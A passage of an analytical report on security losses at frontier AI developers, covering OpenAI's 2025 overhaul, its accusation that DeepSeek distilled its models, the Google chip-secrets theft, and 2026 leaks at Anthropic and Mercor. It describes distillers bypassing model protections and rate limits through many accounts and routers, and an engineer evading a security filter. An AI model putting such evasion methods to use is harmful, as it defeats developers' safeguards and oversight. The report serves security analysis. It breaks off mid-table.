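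OpenAI's own statements are good evidence that it put the June controls into use. The measures it promised in September were still plans, and the main evidence that it carried them out is press coverage from the following year. The intrusion is a plausible cause of OpenAI's decision to divide up internal information, but a weak explanation for the other security changes.

### The overhaul reported in 2025

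On 8 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security to guard against corporate espionage. Several people close to the company told the newspaper that the effort had begun in 2024 and that DeepSeek's release in January 2025 had accelerated it.

Employees called one of the new practices "information tenting". Only people cleared for a project could see its work, and they had to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before discussing it. For example, according to Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025), staff could talk about the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, in open office areas only if they were sure that everyone nearby had clearance.

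OpenAI also kept much of its proprietary technology on computers isolated from outside networks. Systems could connect to the internet only with specific approval. Some rooms in the San Francisco office required a fingerprint scan. The company had tightened security at its data centres, expanded its security staff and begun to vet employees more strictly.

The vetting raised a difficulty because federal and California law bar OpenAI from refusing to hire people over their nationality, as The New York Times had noted a year earlier. Cryptopolitan reported that some insiders and observers feared measures against Chinese espionage would put staff of Asian descent under suspicion.

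Tenting also made work harder. "You either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The same person said OpenAI had since become better at giving people access to the specific things they needed. Such complaints suggest that OpenAI enforced the practice, because staff would be unlikely to find a rule burdensome if it existed only on paper.

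Several parts of the overhaul predated the DeepSeek episode. OpenAI had described its policy on outgoing connections in the same words in June 2024. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so it must have been tenting the project before then, at least four months ahead of DeepSeek's release. Nakasone and Stuckey, whom the press presented as part of the clampdown, had also joined in 2024. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* dated the start of the changes to the summer of 2024.

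DeepSeek could therefore have caused only the later changes. These might include the fingerprint scans, stricter vetting, additional staff and the extension of tenting to more projects, but none of the coverage gives individual dates for them.

### What OpenAI accused DeepSeek of

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as some of the best American models, and DeepSeek reported low training costs. Within days OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train R1. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" the leading American models.

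*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, calls the copied model the "teacher" and the model trained on its answers the "student". OpenAI permits many uses of its models' answers, but its terms of service forbid customers from using them to build a competing model.

OpenAI's accusation became more specific in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on China announced the results of an investigation in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). According to CyberScoop, an OpenAI executive had told the committee that DeepSeek employees bypassed the protections in OpenAI's models "to extract reasoning outputs". R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are better training material than the answers alone, because a model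 trained on them can learn the method as well as the result. OpenAI hid most of o1's steps from users, partly for this reason.

According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for grading. A developer can have its own model write several answers to each question, use a stronger model to score them, and train its model on the best ones. The developer's model then learns from the stronger model's judgement without copying its wording.

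DeepSeek did not comment on the accusations to the Financial Times. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a statement in which DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. This could explain some similarities between the two companies' models. However, the statement concerns the base model, and reasoning outputs would be most useful in the later training that turned it into R1.

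### Which controls could stop distillation

Distillation happens through customer accounts, but the measures the Financial Times described mainly protect files, rooms and conversations inside the company. The table compares how each measure would have worked against the two episodes.

| Control | Against an outsider reading the forum | Against distillation of a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | Partly effective: one stolen login shows less | No effect |
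| Offline systems | Effective only for material kept off the ordinary network | No effect, since customers must be able to reach the model |
| Outgoing connections denied by default | Little effect unless the forum is on the protected network | No effect, since answers go out through the product |
| Fingerprint scans | No effect on a remote intruder | No effect |
| Stricter vetting | No effect on an outsider | Little effect, unless an employee is helping |
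| Limits on accounts, locations and numbers of questions | No effect | Partly effective |
| Hiding the reasoning steps | No effect | Partly effective |

The news reports did not include the last two controls among the physical and internal measures they listed. OODA Loop's version mentions measures OpenAI had added against distillation but doesn't describe them.

Even the limits on customers work only partly. Suppose a competitor wants a million answers. It opens 1,000 accounts and spreads the questions over 30 days, so each account asks about 33 questions a day, as a busy programmer might. More than 400 million people used OpenAI's products every week in March 2025, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), and the company would have to find the 1,000 accounts among them. A limit low enough to stop the competitor would also shut out many paying customers. OpenAI can look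 for other signs, such as accounts that share a payment method or ask similar questions, but the competitor can disguise those too.

OpenAI later described similar disguises in a February 2026 memo to the House committee. It wrote that people linked to DeepSeek were reaching its models through third-party routers, The News reported. A router forwards customers' questions to various companies' models, so the developer sees the router's account, not the customer's. OpenAI also complained of unauthorised resellers. According to Taipei Times (2026), distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite OpenAI's efforts against users who broke its terms.

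The memo shows that OpenAI's separate measures against distillation had not solved the problem a year after R1. It does not show that the 2025 overhaul failed, because fingerprint scanners and offline computers cannot stop people from asking a chatbot questions. In July 2026 the company restricted access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions and required certain users to log in with hardware-backed passkeys, according to Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*. The access restrictions are closer to what a defence against distillation requires, though Mitchell described them mainly as protection for sensitive accounts and advanced models.

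### How much DeepSeek explains

An anonymous person close to OpenAI's security team told the Financial Times that the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". OpenAI contradicted this, saying that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Nobody at OpenAI has said that the 2023 intrusion had a similar effect.

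Both accounts could be true. The insiders said the effort began in 2024, so OpenAI could be right that DeepSeek was not the reason for it, even if DeepSeek made it faster and stricter. The company also had a motive to describe its security as long planned. Its first security post after R1's release, published in March 2025, mentions neither DeepSeek nor the 2023 intrusion. OpenAI used the post to raise its largest reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, and said its responsibility for security grows with its models' abilities.

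A stronger objection is that the controls fit the accusation poorly. If OpenAI had simply wanted to prevent a repeat of the distillation it alleged, it would have concentrated on customer accounts. But the episode could also have led it to lock down its offices. OpenAI had concluded that a Chinese competitor was willing to break its rules to copy its models, and it might reasonably have expected the same competitor, or the Chinese government, to try to steal the model weights next.

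On this reading, though, OpenAI was reacting to what the episode suggested about its competitors, and much of that would have been just as clear without any distillation. R1 showed that a Chinese company was close behind, which made OpenAI's remaining secrets more valuable because a competitor that is nearly level can use a stolen method at once. OpenAI might have feared an R1 trained without distillation enough to take the same measures. This makes the effect of the alleged copying hard to separate from fear of Chinese competition in general.

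Wilkins suggested two further causes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense about a month before the Financial Times report, and Meta had been hiring away its researchers in the preceding weeks, reportedly with signing bonuses of up to nine figures. Both came too late to explain changes that had been under way for months, though the contract might have influenced OpenAI's preparations before it was signed. Meta's offers did give the company a new reason to limit what each researcher knew, since departing employees take that knowledge with them.

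DeepSeek probably accelerated the overhaul, since several people inside OpenAI said it did and the dates are consistent with that, but it can't have started the overhaul. There is no good public evidence of what did, and the 2023 intrusion is one of several candidates.

### Why rivals could hardly respond to the intrusion

For about fifteen months after the all-hands meeting, other developers had no public information about the intrusion. During that time, the leading companies made their promises to the White House and some published their first safety frameworks. There is no public sign that anyone outside OpenAI who negotiated the promises or wrote the frameworks knew that a hacker had recently stolen technical details from OpenAI.

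Rivals may have heard rumours of the intrusion, since everyone at the meeting knew about it and AI researchers often move between companies. A security chief at Google or Anthropic could have heard about the forum breach from a new colleague and quietly restricted access to a similar forum.

Because OpenAI decided not to tell the FBI about the intrusion, the FBI also could not warn other AI developers about the attacker's methods. It can issue such warnings without naming the victim, much as it and two other agencies warned about distillation in September 2026.

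When The New York Times eventually reported the intrusion, it did not explain how the hacker had got in, so rivals had little to act on. They could not tell whether to look for a flaw in their messaging software, a stolen password or a careless contractor. The newspaper noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already locking down their technical operations by then. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had told the newspaper the previous month that if someone else obtained her company's latest technology, it would probably not be hugely harmful to society.

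Rivals learned of the accusations against DeepSeek within days, and they had the same weakness because they also sold access to their models. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April 2026 that Google, Anthropic and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. A security change at one of these companies could therefore be a response to OpenAI's experience or its own. The developers later took some joint action against distillation.

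OpenAI has since described ways to warn other developers sooner. In September 2024 it was considering a centre where AI companies could share information about threats. In March 2025 it said it had given other AI developers details of the methods used in a recent phishing campaign against its employees. It did not say whether it had shared similar details about the 2023 intrusion.

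## Theft by employees: the Google chip-secrets case and later disputes

Linwei Ding, a Google employee, copied about 14,000 pages of the company's internal documents, including designs for its AI chips, between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. During that time he was looking for work in China and preparing to start a company there. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Outsiders know far more about this theft than about the intrusion at OpenAI, because court papers and testimony explain how Ding took the documents and why Google missed it for 19 months.

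### How Ding copied the documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. The data centres contain graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs. Ding's job gave him access to documents on how Google builds, connects and manages thousands of these chips.

According to The Wire China, a news site that covered the trial, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Apple Notes app on his company laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He converted 129 notes on 21 May 2022, and by July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

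Pasting the text into Apple Notes helped him get past WebProtect, a tool Google used to flag suspicious transfers. WebProtect relied on details such as the author's Google identifier and the internal folder a document came from, which did not carry over into the note. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* that a Google security manager explained this to the jury.

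Google had logged Ding's uploads, and its investigators found them quickly once they searched his history. Before then, the volume of data made them hard to spot. Security staff testified that one system recorded about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. Google used an alert to pick out the few events that a person should examine, but it depended on marks that Ding had removed. A simpler rule, such as a warning whenever someone sends a hundred files to a personal account, might have caught him on the first day, but it would also have flagged people backing up family photos.

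Ding began copying in the same month that he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu. In June 2022 Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. That August Yuan asked him about Google's intranet and whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that they covered the documents but not the knowledge a person kept after leaving the job. He was right about general skill and experience, but trade-secret law can also protect a particular secret that someone has memorised.

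Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for running large clusters of AI chips. On 24 November, while still a Google employee, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that funds and trains start-ups. In one slide, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

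### Two warnings in December 2023

Google received its first warning on 2 December, when Ding, who was in China, uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so security staff suspected he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him. Bradley Fuller, an investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December.

Ding told Fuller that he had no other job, was not looking for one, and had saved the files as evidence of his work. He then signed a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had destroyed every copy of Google's confidential information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

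Fuller did not know that Ding's other personal account held more than 1,000 confidential files. Ding did not delete them even after signing the affidavit. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done it after signing.

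Google also missed a discrepancy that its systems were supposed to catch. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes an "Impossible Location Signal", which alerts the security team if an employee's account connects from one place while the employee's badge opens a door in another. On 4, 6 and 8 December, Ding's former intern scanned Ding's badge at the office in California while Ding was in China. Google found out only when investigators watched the camera footage at the end of the month. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring people to come to the office.

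On 28 December Ding tried to open a series of internal documents, some of which he had no permission to see. That night Google received its second warning, when someone outside the company reported his presentation in Beijing. The person's identity is not public. Google suspended his network access an hour later but did not lock his laptop until the next morning. By then he had deleted thousands of PDF files from it, though the copies in his personal account survived.

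Google collected the engineer's laptop on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. The Justice Department announced his arrest and the first charges on 6 March (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).

Google's own monitoring caught 66 of the files. The rest were exposed only because Ding advertised his Google experience on a public stage and a stranger sent in a tip. If Ding had kept quiet, he might have boarded the plane.

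### How much he took

Prosecutors and reporters have published several figures for the theft, which mostly count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first personal account, as prosecutors described them in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Files in the same account, as prosecutors described them in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything that the government said at trial he had transferred by spring 2023 |
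| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part of that material that prosecutors called trade secrets |
| 66 files | The separate upload to a second account in December 2023 |

The first two figures are minimums, so neither contradicts the total of 1,255 documents in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors did not explain in the second indictment why the number had doubled, though they had had another year to review the account. The Justice Department's "more than two thousand pages" refers to the alleged trade secrets, which made up about 8 per cent of the documents but 17 per cent of the pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives 14,000 files, almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages.

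The end dates given for Ding's uploads differ because he kept uploading confidential files until 2 May 2023, but the uploads prosecutors charged him for ended on 17 April.

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed four groups of trade secrets, including specifications for two generations of TPU and for the software that assigns work to the chips. By 2025 prosecutors had sorted the material into seven categories, of which three concerned TPUs, two concerned GPU systems, and two concerned a Google-designed network card that moves data quickly between machines. None covered model weights. Ding took hardware designs and some source-code design documents, which would have helped a competitor build a data centre but not run Google's models.

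Witnesses disagreed about how much the documents would have helped Ding. Government experts testified that he could have skipped much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, work that had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, thought it implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents. But he conceded that some of the information would be valuable to competitors, MLex reported. The two opinions are compatible, since a design can save a competitor from expensive mistakes even if it is too incomplete to copy. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or had opened them after uploading them.

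### Why the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors charged Ding with two offences for each of the seven categories, 14 counts in all. The lesser offence, theft of trade secrets, requires that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each count of theft, and 15 years and $5 million for each count of espionage.

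In 2025, Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Chhabria refused, Courthouse News reported, because the law does not require a government to have done either. Prosecutors had to prove only what Ding knew or intended when he committed the theft.

On 29 January 2026, a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, and the FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The espionage case later failed because of the timing of the evidence. Ding had uploaded the trade secrets by April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with the Chinese state came from that autumn, when he sought government-controlled organisations as customers and applied to a Shanghai talent programme, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. At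 a hearing in May, Chhabria told prosecutors that it was "too great a leap" to infer what Ding had intended in the spring from what he did in November.

Prosecutors tried to connect Ding's intent to a theft by pointing to the downloads of December 2023. By then he clearly hoped to do business with state bodies, so if moving the files to his own computer was also theft, he had that intent when he did it. Chhabria replied that Ding could not steal files he had already stolen. He also doubted that prosecutors had presented the downloads to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors argued that the uploads and downloads were part of one continuing scheme.

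On 29 June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication at trial that Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties or that Ding planned to give the secrets to officials. Chhabria concluded that, at most, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

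The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributed the acquittal to prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding was working for China. This is slightly misleading, because he could have been guilty without working for anyone in the government if he expected the government to benefit when he took the files.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution to Google. Reports differ on the size of the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret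 theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

On 19 October, the US government imposed sanctions on five entities connected to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). It did not have to prove espionage under the law it used, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five but do not freeze their assets. Prosecutors had argued at trial that Ding deceived MiraclePlus too, by setting up an email account in the name of a Google vice president and using it to give himself a reference.

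### Were Google's precautions reasonable?

US law protects information as a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The trial therefore covered Google's security as well as Ding's conduct.

In the indictment, prosecutors listed many precautions that Google had taken. Google guarded its buildings and controlled entry with badges. It required two-factor authentication, checked each device that joined its network and logged file transfers. Employees signed confidentiality agreements and took security training. Google automatically limited network access for staff travelling in China, although this did not stop Ding from uploading the 66 files there. Prosecutors also said that only employees whose jobs related to the trade secrets could see them.

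Ding's lawyers disputed that last claim, arguing that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a little over 180,000 employees at the end of 2023, so if the lawyers were right, the restriction on those documents excluded few people.

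Ding's lawyers also attacked Google's labelling of confidential documents. Some of the 105 documents carried no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked a cartoon as confidential. Grant Fondo, one of the lawyers, told the jury that "no one seemed to know what the system was" (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). He added that Google had already published some of the information in patents. This argument was stronger in principle, because published information is no longer secret, but a patent rarely contains every detail an engineer needs to build the invention.

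The jury convicted Ding on every theft count, so it must have accepted that Google's measures were reasonable for at least some documents in each category. That is a much lower standard than effective security, which no victim of theft could meet. A developer can therefore satisfy a court with controls that did not detect an employee copying documents for almost a year.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats had been "horrific".

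The law gives companies some incentive to improve their security. The defence made good use of the open access and confused labels, and a lawyer would probably advise another AI developer to fix both before any trial. But labels mainly help in court, since they don't prevent an employee from deliberately copying a confidential document.

### Changes at Google and its rivals

Google has not publicly described any control it introduced because of Ding. Its staff testified about how they had missed him, and its statement after the verdict thanked the jury. Expert evidence might have covered Google's response to the theft, but MLex reported that Chhabria ruled one expert's views on that response and on Google's practices went beyond proper expert opinion. Google has probably closed the gap its security staff described in open court, because any employee could now read how to exploit it, but this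 is an inference.

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, two months after the indictment in the chip-secrets case. The framework's security levels are meant to protect model weights rather than chip secrets.

Rivals knew much more about this theft than about the one at OpenAI. The indictment, public from March 2024, described which app Ding had used, how he had converted the files and where he had sent them. A security team at Anthropic or Microsoft could have tested the same steps on one of its own laptops. Some may have done so, but no frontier developer appears to have announced a change and cited the Ding case as the reason.

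Among Google's rivals, OpenAI came closest in timing, publishing a post about its controls on research systems three months after the indictment. But the post doesn't mention Ding, and the controls it describes apply to servers, while he used a laptop. The stricter staff vetting reported in 2025 would be more relevant to theft by an employee, though insiders linked OpenAI's faster pace in tightening security to DeepSeek.

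The case also offered little new to experienced security staff. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020. Google had therefore already learned, at great expense, what a departing engineer can take, but it still missed Ding's theft.

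Controls designed for model weights would have done little to stop Ding. A page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 14,000 pages come to 42 megabytes. Under RAND's example of an output limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, copying the largest LLaMA model would take 37 years, but copying those pages would take less than five days. Ding's files also included 4,374 screenshots. At half a megabyte each, these would take another seven and a half months to copy, and he spent more than eleven months copying files. RAND intended the limit for servers that hold weights, not for office laptops, but the calculation shows why a developer that protects its models well can still leave its documents exposed.

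Restricting who can read a document works better against this kind of theft, because employees can't copy documents they can't open. OpenAI does this with information tenting, though complaints about the practice show its drawbacks. Google's engineers presumably had wide access because it helped them solve problems that involved several teams.

### Lawsuits against departing employees

Later disputes have mostly concerned people moving between American companies. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had worked on its Grok model. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage in July, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that he had renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. In September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI and ordered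 him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection.

If xAI's account is right, it caught Li within weeks, while Google took 19 months to catch Ding. In both cases, the company found the copying in its records after the files had left its systems. A court can then temporarily bar the employee from a particular job, but it can't be certain of recovering every copy.

xAI went on to sue OpenAI itself in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI was hiring its staff to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not alleged enough about wrongdoing by OpenAI rather than by the departing employees. Such suits give a hiring company a reason to keep a rival's files off its own systems. This is a security change of a sort, but it protects the company from liability and does nothing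 to protect its secrets.

In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued a competitor, Mercor, and a former employee. It alleged that the employee had moved more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive. Prosecutors had described the same kind of transfer to a personal cloud account in Ding's indictment 18 months earlier.

Blocking such uploads would not stop a determined employee. In February 2026 US prosecutors charged two sisters who had worked at Google, and the husband of one of them, with stealing secrets about phone processors. They alleged that Google's systems had detected one sister's transfers in August 2023 and that she signed an affidavit, four months before Ding signed his, denying that she had shared anything. According to prosecutors, members of the group also photographed computer screens, which creates no upload for a company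 to log.

Companies have used both lawsuits and technical controls, but the public record covers lawsuits better than internal changes such as new rules for employees' laptops. The lawsuits also depend on the controls, since a company needs logs to show what an employee took and has to persuade the court that it made reasonable efforts to protect it. The cases don't show whether any company strengthened its controls because of another company's loss. For example, xAI could have had its monitoring in place long before its staff learned of the Ding case.

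Lawsuits are especially attractive to employers in California, where most frontier developers are based. State law voids nearly all agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a trade-secret claim is one of the few ways to restrain an engineer who leaves. Criminal prosecution is slower, and its deterrent effect is uncertain. Ding lost his career at Google and woke to armed officers breaking down his door, but he was sentenced to less than a year, almost 32 months after Google referred the case.

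Insiders are also awkward to cover in a safety framework, and some developers have exempted certain insiders from the attackers they promise to stop.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Rules against leaks can also apply to people who share information for the sake of safety. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

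The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

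The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an employee may be required to talk to an outside evaluator and still send it something that company policy forbids. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions allowed and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 raised a similar problem. By his account, the alleged leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers. In both disputes, the recipients' criticism could have improved the company's safety work, unlike that of the investors Ding sought in Beijing.

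Outside evaluators need some confidential information to judge whether a model is dangerous. This may include how the company trained the model, what its own tests found and which safeguards it has switched off for the evaluation. Competitors would like to know much of this too. Classifying all of it as secret wouldn't solve the problem, because the company alone would then decide what its evaluators learn, and letting each researcher decide what to send would leave the company with no control over its secrets.

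A clear written agreement would help by stating what evaluators may receive, who may send it and how quickly the company must answer a request. Without one, a cautious employee will send less than the rules permit. That would reduce the risk of a leak but make the company more likely to overlook a dangerous flaw in its own model.

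## Losses through suppliers, contractors and publishing errors in 2026

Between late March and mid-May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral each lost control of some internal material, as did Mercor, which supplies training data to several competing developers. Anthropic published its own files by mistake. The other losses began at a contractor or in free software that the victims had installed, so tighter rules for the developers' own employees would have done little to prevent them. None of the companies has reported losing model weights.

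### Anthropic's two publishing errors

In late March, Fortune discovered that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could open them. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model that Anthropic called both "Mythos" and "Capybara". According to the draft, the model was larger and more capable than Opus, Anthropic's top tier at the time, and posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

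A few days later, on 31 March, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. A more exact count of about 512,000 lines also circulated widely.

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public service programmers use to download software. A company that wants to keep its code private normally uploads only a version that computers can run but people find very hard to read. This time Anthropic also uploaded the original code, and someone pointed this out on X.

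The leaked code was for Claude Code's "harness", the software around the language model that lets it use other programs, gives it instructions and restricts what it does. Some of the tool's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could improve its own product by studying the code. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, was more worried that the code would reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which could help an attacker get around its safeguards.

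Customers already had the finished version on their own computers, and a patient engineer could probably have worked out much of the harness from it. The leak saved competitors time, but it may not have revealed much that they couldn't have learned without it.

Anthropic described the release as a packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach, and said it was introducing measures to prevent another, but did not describe them. Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards worked as designed and still let through half a million lines of private code, which suggests a gap in the checks.

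An early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, Nolan reported. Anthropic removed the software and took the public code down, but didn't make sure that the leak couldn't happen again. Thirteen months later it made much the same mistake with a far more valuable product. The technical causes may have differed, but Anthropic would have caught both mistakes with a simple program that lists the files in each release and stops the upload if it finds original source code.

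Its main rivals had less to learn from the episode. OpenAI and Google had deliberately published the source code of their command-line programming tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in 2025, so the same error would have done them little harm.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce and judge training material for AI models. Its customers in early 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Mercor may need to know which data a customer wants, how people should label it and what the customer is trying to teach its model. An intruder at Mercor could therefore learn about several competitors' methods at once.

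The attack that reached Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). This gave the group the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. TeamPCP used them to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them.

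The Next Web dated the altered versions to 27 March, but LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that both were available for about 40 minutes. Users downloaded LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, or roughly 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions, but Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected.

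Mercor acknowledged in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. It also said that it had "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, but "quickly" is an overstatement if the intruder had access for most of that week.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to the hackers and court filings, this included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Mercor has not confirmed those amounts. Its spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the gang's claims when the company first acknowledged the breach, as reported in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*.

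The number of people affected is also unclear. The first lawsuit put it at more than 40,000, while Mercor later said the intruder had obtained sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both could be right, since 40,000 is 0.8 per cent of five million.

The developers were mainly concerned about whether the intruder had obtained their training methods. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets and information about secret projects. In a closing statement on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers ran the work on their own platforms. Model weights were probably never at risk, since a training-data supplier does not need a copy of them.

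Mercor said it had audited all the outside software it relied on, started replacing its passwords and keys regularly, tightened its network controls, introduced round-the-clock monitoring and hired independent researchers to try to break in. Replacing keys regularly would shorten the time a stolen key stays useful, so at least part of the programme addresses the route the intruder took. Most of these measures are ordinary good practice, and it is a little surprising that a company holding several frontier developers' secrets was only now announcing them.

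LiteLLM rebuilt its release process as well. On 30 March it published a clean version through a new system with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Such a repair can protect every company that uses the library, even those that never heard about the attack. But *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers broke into the rebuilt process on 21 October and published another version that stole credentials. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

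### How Mercor's customers reacted

Mercor's four large AI customers learned of the breach at about the same time, but only Meta visibly changed its relationship with the company.

| Customer | Early April 2026 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Suspended work indefinitely | Had ended its work with Mercor |
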